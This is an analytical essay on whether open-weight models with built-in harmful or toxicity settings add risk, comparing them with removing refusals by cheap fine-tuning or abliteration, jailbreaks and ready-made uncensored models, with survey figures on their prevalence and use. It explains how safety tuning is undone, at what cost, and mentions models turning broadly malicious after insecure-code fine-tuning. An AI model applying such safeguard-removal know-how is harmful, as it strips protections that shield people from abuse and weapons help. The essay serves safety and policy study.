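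In Si and colleagues' tests, the released model's general-purpose mode was less safe than the ordinary Qwen3-8B it came from. Across six test sets, 62.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 70.8% for Qwen3-8B. Most of the difference came from HarmBench, where the figures were 62% and 99%. These results don't really support their claim that the released model exposes only safe behaviours. They acknowledge that this mode gives up some safety for usefulness and describe it as unsuited to high-risk settings. Users of the public model can select it with one sentence, though it is far milder than the negative mode. Qihoo 360's *MergeR1-32B*, a later model with four times as many parameters, also has positive and general-purpose modes that users select with a plain sentence.

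Withholding the weights keeps the finished negative mode away from casual users. It is a weaker obstacle for a competent team, because the method is public, anyone can download the model that wrote the harmful answers, and Si and colleagues trained their model on eight GPUs, the specialised chips used for this work.

### Reasons for building a harmful mode

Si and colleagues built the negative mode for red-teaming inside a company. Testers need harmful answers and hostile prompts to check their defences against, and they often get these from a separate model without safety training. A mode inside the main model would save the cost of building and running that separate model. This is a sensible reason to build the mode but not to publish it, since the testing happens in-house.

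They also found that harmful answers can help make a model safer. They compared two models fine-tuned only on safe answers written by Qwen3-8B. For the first model, Qwen3-8B wrote the safe answers on their own, and the fine-tuned model scored 77.55 on the English questions. For the second, it wrote each safe answer alongside a harmful one and a refusal, and the fine-tuned model scored 93.03. The contrast presumably made the safe answers better.

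Training on all three kinds of answer, with the tokens, raised the score further to 97.55. But Si and colleagues got 97.58 by giving the model that scored 93.03 a second round of training, in which it learned to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. The resulting model has no negative mode. On the Chinese questions, the three-mode model scored higher, 95.03 to 92.80. So the tokens save a stage of training and may add a little safety, but a developer can get most of the benefit without putting a harmful mode in the weights.

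Entertainment is a better argument for publishing the model. NVIDIA named games, education, business and accessibility as uses when it announced SteerLM. Only games have an obvious use for more toxicity, since a school, for example, would want the setting at 0. A game that runs on the player's own computer would also need the model's weights there, so running the model on a company's server wouldn't always work.

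Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, make the most careful case for adjustable safety. They point out that rules differ between countries and that some professions need material that general-purpose assistants refuse to produce. In their system, CoSA, an organisation describes its rules in ordinary language and the model follows them. Their test scenarios include a game studio that allows slurs, threats, blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs, and a prosecutor who has to discuss why an attacker chose victims of a particular race. Another is a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that wants stricter rules than usual, with no alcohol in its stories.

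An uncensored model would serve these customers badly. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 prompts, each paired with a description of what was allowed, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but against the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the rules in its prompt | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Safety training removed, with the rules in its prompt | 15.8% | 34.3% |
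| Trained to follow such rules (CoSA) | 52.0% | 5.2% |

These figures are for the kinds of rules the CoSA model was trained on. It did somewhat worse on unfamiliar ones, where 42.8% of its answers were helpful and within the rules, and 8.0% were helpful but broke them. In a smaller test with human judges and realistic scenarios, the figures were 77% and 8%.

The ordinary model refused too much, and the one without safety training ignored the studio's limits. A precise control is therefore very useful to a legitimate user, who has limits to keep. It is much less useful to someone who wants abusive output of any kind, because that person can use a model that ignores every rule. This is the best reason I can find in the literature for offering such controls, and it supports offering precise ones rather than a single "unfiltered" switch.

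### Permission to use the controls

These researchers all discuss misuse but reach different conclusions. Dong and colleagues would expose only some attributes to most users, but they also say developers should have explicit control over a model's values rather than having to accept fixed ones. Si and colleagues meant their tokens to stay on a company's server, hidden from end users.

Zhang and colleagues are the strictest, and would never give end users direct access to the adjustable model. An authorised person, such as the studio's safety expert, would submit a description of the rules. The company providing the model would review the description and change it where necessary, and the studio's staff would get a version of the model with those rules in place.

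CoSA's review doesn't work once the weights are published. It depends on the provider controlling the system prompt, but anyone who downloads the model can write that prompt, which makes them the applicant, reviewer and end user. Publishing only a version with approved rules wouldn't help, because the rules are text placed before the conversation and the underlying model is the same. Zhang and colleagues trained that model to follow descriptions that allow various combinations of risks, and it could often follow descriptions that allow risks left out of its training.

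The developer of an open model can limit which attributes users control, but only by choosing them before training. SteerLM has no hate-speech label, so a user who downloads the model has no hate-speech score to raise. Dong and colleagues did train it with toxicity, violence and inappropriateness labels, and hiding those from the sample code would have done very little to stop users from raising those scores.

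### Fixed limits and added refusals

Two designs from 2026 are meant to keep some flexibility while limiting what a user can switch on. The first, PACT, comes from several of the people who developed magic tokens and is described in *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It divides the rules into two layers. A fixed global policy covers the gravest risks, such as child exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. A user policy, written in the prompt, covers everything else.

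PACT, which is also based on Qwen3-8B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It first checks the request against the global policy. If the request matches, PACT refuses or redirects the user to something constructive, without applying the user policy. Otherwise it identifies the type of risk and applies the user policy for that type, which may mean complying. The training data included attempts to make the global policy permissive, each paired with a refusal.

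The flexible layer works well. On risk categories that were new to it and that the user policy allowed, PACT scored 0.885, compared with 0.541 for the best competitor. The score multiplies an answer's helpfulness by +1 if the answer fits the policy and by −1 if it doesn't. The written reasoning seems essential, because without it PACT's overall score on this test fell from 0.557 to 0.234.

The fixed layer is weaker than the term "non-overridable" suggests. With only the global policy in force, 12% of PACT's answers to the WildJailbreak prompts were unsafe. Si and colleagues list further weaknesses, including attacks that hijack the written reasoning. They recommend using PACT only where an institution oversees it, because people could misuse the option to comply, yet they plan to release the models and the training data. Nobody can guarantee oversight of a downloaded model, and the data they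 generated includes a complying answer for each risky prompt.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, avoid the problem by using tokens only to add refusals. They froze the weights of two ordinary Llama models and trained a few extra input vectors, which act like invented words, for each of five topics unsuitable for children (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex). Putting the alcohol vectors in front of a request makes the model refuse if the request is about alcohol. For harmless requests, the training penalised any difference between the model's predictions with and without the vectors.

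With five vectors per topic and one topic switched on, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 99.8% of the requests it was meant to refuse and 4.3% of those it should have answered. With four topics on, the figures were 100% and 1.8%. The test used only 600 requests, and Peng and colleagues say their data may miss many difficult cases.

MOSAIC's tokens can only add refusals, so they would give a malicious user essentially nothing. They also offer limited protection, since a teenager running the model at home can leave them out. MOSAIC suits a publisher that wants no alcohol in its stories, but it can't help a game writer who needs a convincing villain or a tester who needs harmful answers.

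## How easily can ordinary open weights be made to do the same?

People can get harmful output without a model that has a harmful setting. They can download a base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, or download a safety-tuned model and remove its refusals with further training. A base model needs no alteration but takes careful prompting. Removing refusals requires knowing how to fine-tune and, going by recent figures, costs between tens of dollars and about $1,200.

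### Working with a base model

Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so a base model contains nearly all the knowledge its safety-tuned version does. But it hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so the user has to find a suitable opening for it to continue and then sort through the outputs.

Ordinary open weights can easily be made to produce crude abuse. In Pei and colleagues' test, OPT-6.7B continued toxic openings, and human raters judged 56% of its continuations toxic. If an opening works that often, three attempts will produce at least one toxic continuation about 91% of the time.

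Abuse that targets a particular person or continues over a conversation is harder to get. The opening has to convey who is speaking, to whom and in what tone, and the model may still change the subject or start writing the victim's replies.

Technical help is probably even harder to get from a base model. The model continues text in the same manner, so a clumsy question tends to get the kind of answer such questions get on the web, which is often wrong. An expert could write a prompt that an expert's answer would naturally follow, but would need the help less.

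A base model may not be the better choice for someone who wants bad behaviour. In Hoscilowicz's small test, an encouraging prompt worked better on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 than on the base version. Neither that test nor the one by Pei and colleagues measured whether the output would help anyone do harm, so the quality of a base model's harmful output is mostly inferred.

### What it costs to remove refusals

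Basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into open-weight models, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects several of the best-known figures, which date from 2023. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with about a hundred training examples.

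Open-weight models have become far more capable since then, but the cost is still small. *Kimi K2.5*, an automatically written news digest, summarises an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model of that name. The evaluators found the model's abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. With under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, one tester reduced the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its core abilities.

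The blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a more recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Casper and colleagues write that even if a model resists thousands of steps of further training, tampering with it "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars".

These figures are hard to compare, because the models differ in size and computing costs don't cover most of the work. At $100 an hour, the ten hours of specialist time spent on Kimi K2.5 would cost $1,000, twice the limit on computing costs. Someone also has to collect suitable training examples, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI says that undoing safeguards is often cheap, but that the effort required varies and isn't always clear.

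Still, any of these sums is tiny compared with the cost of making the model. Bengio and colleagues say leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and $500 is only 0.0005% of $100 million. Altering such a model is therefore well within the budget of groups that could never have built one.

Closed models, which run on a company's server, can also be easy to jailbreak. AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they have tried. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Open-weight models took much less time to jailbreak than well-defended closed models, but about as long as poorly defended ones. Unlike with open-weight models, though, a company can still fix the weakness in a closed model on its own server.

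### Models with little to remove

Some open-weight models refuse so unreliably that an attacker would fine-tune them mainly for convenience. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated cyberattacks and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in this result because it competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, and keeps its own weights private. But the success rates are high enough that a test somewhat more favorable to GLM-5.3 would probably lead to the same conclusion.

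Other models refuse much more. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes an audit of 21 open-weight models on four sets of test questions. Some model families refused many harmless requests along with harmful ones, while others stayed helpful but answered more harmful requests. This balance changed little across a family's generations and sizes. The work needed to remove refusals therefore depends a good deal on the starting model.

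The audit also found that models from every family often refused harmless requests that mentioned prominent racial or religious groups, yet consistently failed to block attacks on disabled people. A toxicity setting would therefore add little to what ordinary safety-tuned models already write when asked to attack disabled people.

### Why a little training is enough

Safety tuning affects which requests a model refuses far more than it affects the model's knowledge. The model learns chemistry, programming and insults during pretraining, over trillions of tokens. Safety tuning then adds a tendency to begin a refusal when a request looks harmful, and removing that tendency doesn't involve teaching the model any chemistry.

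*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper about models that write code, measured the change by estimating how likely five models were to open an answer with one of 22 typical refusal phrases. The probability ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across the models before harmful fine-tuning, and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. The paper also examined which words were most likely at each layer. Refusal words emerged in the later layers of the original models, but after harmful fine-tuning, words of agreement and fragments of code appeared instead.

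The opening of an answer matters because a language model continues from what it has already written. It will probably refuse if the answer begins with an apology and write more code if it begins with working code. Shifting the probabilities of a few opening words can therefore change the rest of the answer.

Refusal is also a fairly general tendency, so training examples about one subject can weaken it in others, whereas a model has to learn facts more or less one at a time. Harmful conduct seems to spread between subjects in a similar way. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

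The best evidence that the knowledge survives safety tuning comes from "unlearning", further training meant to suppress dangerous knowledge rather than just the willingness to share it. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. A hundred examples can't hold much of a scientific field, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained without the filtered biology documents, resisted far more training.

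Safety tuning affects more than the first few words of a response. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, harmful fine-tuning also rotated the models' internal representation of harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. This substantial change suggests that the altered models process harmful requests differently as well as opening their answers differently, but it took only a little training to produce.

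Cheap fine-tuning, like a steering control, can't supply knowledge that was never in the weights. More ambitious training can raise a model's abilities, but only to a limited extent. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the company's open-weight gpt-oss still fell short of its closed model o3 after training meant to make it as dangerous as possible.

### How good is the altered model?

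Removing refusals seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly. Kimi K2.5 kept its core abilities, according to the digest. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B solved 72.5% of a set of school mathematics problems after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful material. Versions protected by three different defences scored between 63.5% and 70%, so in this test the defences harmed the model's mathematics more than the undefended attack did.

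A drop in refusals doesn't show that the new answers are dangerous, though. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports how often models complied with risky requests as training went on, and how often a safety classifier judged their answers harmful. The compliance rate was generally higher than the harmfulness rate, because a model can accept a request and still write something safe. In the smallest model, with about a billion parameters, the two rates often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth rounds of training, it complied more and more but wrote fewer harmful answers, possibly because small models write less coherently.

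The drop in Kimi K2.5's refusals to 5% showed that the model would answer, but not that its answers were correct or that a beginner could follow them. AISI gives the same caution about its own jailbreak results. In the audit of 21 models, estimates of harmful compliance depended strongly on which judge scored the borderline answers.

Harmful fine-tuning can also backfire on the person who does it. If training a model to write insecure code makes it give malicious advice on other subjects, a criminal who trains a model for a single purpose may get bad advice from it too. A narrow control token, if it works as intended, does not affect the rest of the model's behaviour when the token is switched off.

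Fine-tuning can push a model towards anything for which there are examples, whereas explicit settings cover only the attributes that the developer labelled. AISI studied how far conversations with language models shifted people's political views and found that small open models trained specifically to persuade could rival larger and more expensive ones. The training also made their claims less accurate, but that may not deter a propagandist. SteerLM has no persuasion setting, so someone who wanted this effect would have to train for it anyway.

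### Losing refusals by accident

Safeguards can weaken even when nobody intends it. In *RefusalGuard*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on only school mathematics, though the loss was smaller than with harmful material. Maini and colleagues relied on the same effect when they tested SafeLM. Casper and colleagues add that some other routine changes, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, can impair its safety.

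A plausible reason is that ordinary training examples nearly always show a question followed by a helpful answer. A model trained on thousands of these and no refusals learns to answer rather than refuse, even if none of the examples contain anything harmful.

Accidental weakening is a poor substitute for a harmful setting because it is partial and unpredictable. But it means many well-meant adaptations of an open-weight model may refuse less than the original without their makers knowing. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence of how safe its adaptations are, and that no mechanism exists for testing the adaptations before people use them. The comparison with an explicit setting should include these adapted models, since a harmful request may succeed on one of them without further work.

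### Filters outside the model

Companies that host models often use filters to check users' requests and the models' answers. A filter is a separate program that the model doesn't need in order to run, so even if a developer publishes a filter with the weights, anyone can run the model without it.

The news site Forkast writes that providers' restrictions used to hold back offensive cyber abilities like those of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Now anyone with enough computing power can host the model without a provider. AISI observes that private copies also run without monitoring.

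According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, filters published with a model can still protect against accidents and unsophisticated users, and give other developers something to build into their products. For example, a teenager using a homework app built on an open-weight model would have no easy way around the app's filter, but would face no filter when running the model on its own.

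SteerLM's default of `toxicity:0` likewise protects only the people who leave it alone.

### The alternatives beside an explicit setting

The table compares the routes for a person who has already downloaded a model and has a machine that can run it.

| Route | Money | Skill | Time | Quality of harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn up an explicit setting | None | Change one value | Seconds | Depends on the developer: slight in SteerLM, strong in Si and colleagues' unpublished three-mode model |
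| Prompt a base model | None | Write suitable openings and judge the results | Fresh effort for each task | Good enough for crude abuse, probably unreliable for instructions |
| Remove a safety-tuned model's refusals | Tens of dollars to about $1,200, once | Fine-tune a model | Minutes to about ten hours, once | Close to the original model's ability |

Hardware can cost far more than any of this. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed the same way needs about 4 gigabytes. However, a steerable model needs roughly the same hardware as an ordinary one of the same size, so this expense doesn't favour either.

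The difference in cost between the routes hardly matters to anyone with a serious purpose. A fraud gang or an intelligence service won't give up over $500. That is a lot for a bored teenager, but not knowing how to fine-tune would stop the teenager sooner.

Fine-tuning currently has the advantage on quality because people can apply it to the most capable open-weight models. In Anthropic's tests, which Vonk describes, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, did so in 56. SteerLM codes poorly, so it would be useless for this at any toxicity setting. If a developer published a model as able as GLM-5.3 with an "unfiltered" token, users could get the same quality as from the fine-tuned model without having to train it.

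A model with its refusals removed will write abuse on request but will usually be polite otherwise, while one with its toxicity turned up may be rude to everyone.

Ready-made uncensored models matter so much to the comparison because only one person has to pay to remove a model's refusals, and only once. If 10,000 people used the same altered copy, $500 of computing would come to five cents each, and only the person who altered it would need to know anything about training.

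How a beginner would fare alone is much less certain. The figures for cost and time come mostly from professionals, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to devise a comparable jailbreak. To estimate how much an explicit harmful setting helps novices, researchers would need to give untrained people a budget and a deadline, let some use a model with such a setting and others an ordinary model, and compare how many in each group obtained output that could actually hurt somebody.

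The answer would also go out of date quickly, because fine-tuning is largely a software task and AI systems are getting better at software. In AISI's tests, the best models of mid-2025 succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from almost never in late 2023. A beginner with a capable and willing AI assistant may soon need little skill to fine-tune a model.

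## Who uses uncensored models, and how easy are they to get?

Few people need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because others have already done so and published the results. Thousands of these uncensored models are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. At least one recent model had an uncensored variant the day after its release.

Researchers know much more about how many of these models exist than about who uses them, because many run unmonitored on people's own machines.

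### Counting the models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "abliterated". Abliteration is a permanent form of activation steering in which someone finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and edits the weights to remove it.

By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. It missed altered models whose makers didn't use the search terms, and it may have included some unaltered models, since "roleplay" was one of the terms. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a similar search in which an AI classifier rejected 30% of 17,727 results as irrelevant.

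Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, also looked for uncensored models that aren't labelled as uncensored. A model's page often names the model it came from and the data its maker used, and Lin and colleagues turned these links into a graph. They started with 2,436 models and 171 datasets whose status was clear from their descriptions, then trained a neural network to infer the status of the rest from their own descriptions and their neighbours in the graph. For example, a model fine-tuned from an uncensored model on toxic text is probably uncensored too, even if its page doesn't mention it.

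| Survey | How it found the models | Latest data | Uncensored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Search words | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Search words, then links between models and datasets | July 2025 | 11,598, including 8,647 compressed copies |
| 10a Labs | Search words, then an AI classifier | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |

Compressed copies store a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Without these copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to about 3,000, close to 10a Labs' figure for originals.

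Lin and colleagues define "uncensored" more broadly than the other two surveys do. They count any model without safeguards, including Mistral-7B, an ordinary base model with 20 million downloads. Ten models account for nearly half of the downloads in their survey, so their download figures don't reliably show how popular altered models are.

### Do uncensored models really comply?

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models and five ordinary ones on 50 unsafe requests, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer complied, in part or in full. Its ratings matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary models.

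The gap was wider for some kinds of request. Ordinary models almost never gave harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack, while the altered ones gave them more than 75% of the time. One poorly safeguarded model also raised the average for ordinary models by complying with 39% of requests. The other four averaged about 14%.

The test defines "unsafe" broadly, because Sokhansanj wrote some requests to match European and Chinese regulations. One asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few people outside China would consider harmful. The test also didn't check whether the instructions in the models' responses would work.

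Size made little difference among the altered models, and one with about 14 billion parameters came sixth out of 20. But that was the smallest size Sokhansanj tested, and the most common size in the survey was about 8 billion, so the result doesn't cover the models that are easiest to run at home.

Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with different models and requests. They put 55 harmful questions to each of 84 uncensored and 22 safety-tuned models, then searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. The uncensored models answered without refusing 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the safety-tuned models. The uncensored models' rate was highest for malware, at 89%, and much lower for hate, insults and violence, at 53%. Similarly, compliance in Sokhansanj's test rose least for requests involving bias and stereotypes.

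People who remove refusals seem to want compliance more than hostility, which matters for a toxicity setting. Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of the 11,598 models for advertised uses. They found that 3,446 offered erotic or similar role-play, but only 238, about 2%, offered hateful or insulting speech.

### Downloads are not people

The models in Sokhansanj's survey had 43.1 million downloads, but nobody knows how many people downloaded them, because Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user. One person may download the same model every day to run it on a fresh cloud machine, and a single downloaded copy can be shared with thousands of people. Sokhansanj couldn't find a download figure for 837 of the repositories.

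Models from five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and models from 20 accounts received 85.8%. Sokhansanj's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the "top 5%" of providers, which would be 65 accounts and greatly understates how concentrated the downloads were. Most users apparently get their models from a few well-known sources.

Uncensored models make up a small part of all open-model use. The whole collection had been downloaded about as often as one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 38.4 million downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal records to count 2.2 billion downloads of all kinds of models between 2020 and 2025. It counts at most one download per user per model per day, which is stricter than Sokhansanj's measure. The collection's downloads are about 2% of that total, but this is only a rough guide, because the stricter count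 overstates the uncensored share and including image and search models understates it.

The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In September, Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, counted 8,159 models with the word "abliterated". Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models of all kinds by the end of 2025, and theCUBE Research puts the total at 2.96 million by August 2026, so abliterated models make up about 0.3% of the collection.

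The share is larger when measured by new uploads. According to 10a Labs, uploads of uncensored models peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. Over the first seven months of that year, people uploaded 180 to 210 new variants of Qwen models every day, or roughly 5,400 to 6,300 a month, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. At their peak, uncensored uploads from all model families therefore equaled between a seventh and a fifth of the number of new Qwen variants.

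A person looking for an uncensored model needs only one good one, and many of these uploads probably get little use. About 86% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to theCUBE Research.

### A day behind the original

No survey measures the usual delay between a model's release and its first uncensored variant, but Engenious, a company blog, gives dates for one case. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B appeared on Hugging Face on 14 August 2026 with its safety training in place. An independent uploader published an abliterated version the next day, and a version for home computers followed a day later. By 17 August, people had downloaded the first of these 4,285 times.

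This may be faster than usual, because Qwen is a popular family and many people were probably waiting for the model. But Sokhansanj's data also show surges in uncensored models after major releases.

How soon an altered version appears matters because people lose interest in open models quickly. According to Hugging Face, interest peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If the Qwen case is typical, an altered version appears before most of that interest has passed. A harmful setting built into the original would save users about a day of waiting for one.

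Producing the variants has also become easier. In late 2025 a developer released a program that automates abliteration. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original uncensored models per month before the release and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts making them rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. By March 2026 there were more than two original uncensored models for each of the roughly 1,500 mainline open models that *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks.

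Original uncensored models have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each on Hugging Face, mostly made by people who were not involved in altering the models. Three accounts made 52% of these copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that other copies of the same models remain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites.

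### Models sold on user control

For a while, hardware limited what most people could do with large uncensored models, because few companies offered them as an online service. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one such model among 529 models on OpenRouter, a service where developers rent access to models.

Several companies now sell access to uncensored models. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers altered versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 through a choice of providers, so customers can use models too large for their own computers. Download counts don't include this use.

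A start-up called Abliteration launched an altered version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026, the same month that Zhipu AI released the original. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 reported the launch in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), adding that the service still blocks text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. It also quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who was alarmed that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight.

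Abliteration markets its product as a way to control AI, promising "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't" on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. Customers start with a model that no longer refuses requests and add their own rules, which the company's software enforces. This is close to what Zhang and colleagues wanted for their game studio and publisher, except that the provider doesn't have to approve the rules. The company could in principle watch for misuse, but it advertises that it keeps no customer data by default.

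Dolphin is one of the best-known families of uncensored models. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, commissioned a version from Dolphin's creator and reports that it refuses only 2.2% of the requests in the company's censorship test. Hobbyists then made 73 compressed copies of this version. According to 10a Labs, Dolphin is popular mainly because a widely used catalogue of models for home computers includes it by default. Anyone using the catalogue can install it with a single command.

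### What people do with them

The software that people build around the models and publish shows most clearly how the models are used. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Dolphin models powered 30% of the projects.

10a Labs classified 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category covers hacking, fraud, malware and other content that exploits the lack of safeguards. An AI model classified the projects, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. The projects attracted little attention, averaging about seven stars (GitHub's version of likes) each.

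In an earlier and smaller search of GitHub, two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues reviewed the projects by hand. They found 229 that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them (about 6%) malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. The two studies used different definitions and dates, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely heavily on the other study's 25% figure.

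Lin and colleagues also examined commercial websites and criminal forums:

- They confirmed that 52 web applications ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some offering more than one service.
- One role-play service had over 14,000 active users. Journalists had reported that some of its role-play prompts described child sexual abuse, and users kept finding ways around the service's rules against them.
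- Among 16,106 listings from three underground forums, they found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications, and in the others experienced users recommended models or explained how to use them.

This is good evidence that criminals know about the models and discuss them, but weaker evidence of how much crime the models cause. Lin and colleagues don't count victims or losses, and they describe erotic role-play in general as a malicious service, although much of it is legal between adults. The 32 listings are only 0.2% of those they collected.

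Some criminals didn't need an altered model. Some sellers on the forums claimed their services ran on GPT-J, a 2021 base model that had no refusals to remove.

Other evidence is anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing, and that several X users said they had generated pornography with abliterated models. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries more about the encouragement these models give than the information they provide. Some abliterated models respond to violent plans with enthusiasm, which could influence someone who has no one else to talk to.

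Uncensored models also have ordinary uses. Police can use them to simulate an attack, and security researchers can use them to test their defences. Guézennec, who runs training courses in France, asks Dolphin and Anthropic's Claude the same question to show students what safety training does. Nobody has measured how common these uses are compared with criminal ones.

### Image generators

The harm is much better documented for images. Image generators tend to be far smaller than language models, so people often alter them and run them at home. Sokhansanj left them out of the survey partly for this reason.

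The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, has tracked AI-generated material since 2023. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Of these, 3,440 were videos, up from 13 in 2024 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026).

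The IWF found more AI-generated images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a headline on the same page as its article *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The article itself is about children who report sexual images of themselves that they say somebody faked or manipulated.

These numbers show that people will produce abusive material in quantity once they have the means, but they don't isolate the effect of open weights, because they include material from any kind of generator. They also depend on how much the analysts find. The jump in videos probably came more from a new capability than from easier access, since people could already alter image generators in 2024, but convincing video was much harder to make. If the two 2025 counts cover the same material, still images fell by about a third that year, while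 videos went from almost none to thousands.

The comparison with language models is also limited because text more often needs a further step before it hurts anyone. A sexual image of a child is illegal in itself and can harm a real victim as soon as somebody makes it. A phishing message, by contrast, has to reach someone who believes it, and weapon instructions need someone able to follow them. Abusive messages are the closest match to images, since sending one is enough to do harm.

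### Is the demand already met?

One reading of the evidence is that publishing a harmful setting would add very little, because people who want a compliant model can already get one. They can download one for free in a size that suits their computer, or rent a larger one. Compared with these models, SteerLM would be a poor choice for almost any harmful purpose.

But the popularity of ready-made variants also suggests that convenience matters. The accounts in Sokhansanj's survey averaged about 33,000 downloads each, so probably far more people use altered models than publish them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes a similar point in an interview with Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distributing the altered models freely raises a separate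 concern because it gives everyone access to them.

10a Labs provides the best evidence that convenience changes behaviour. People published about 30 new applications of uncensored models a month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began to accelerate in mid-2025, before automated abliteration sharply increased the number of models. The increase coincided with the growth of the catalogue that offers Dolphin by default. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that catalogue, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

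Developers seem to build on whatever is easiest to install, and adding more models seems to matter less. The evidence is only suggestive, because AI applications of every kind were multiplying in 2025 and 10a Labs didn't compare the uncensored ones with the rest. More applications also don't necessarily mean more harm.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different amounts of convenience. Ready-made variants spared people the considerable work of learning how to alter a model. A built-in setting would spare them finding a variant, judging its quality and perhaps waiting a day, which is a small convenience for someone already looking for an uncensored model.

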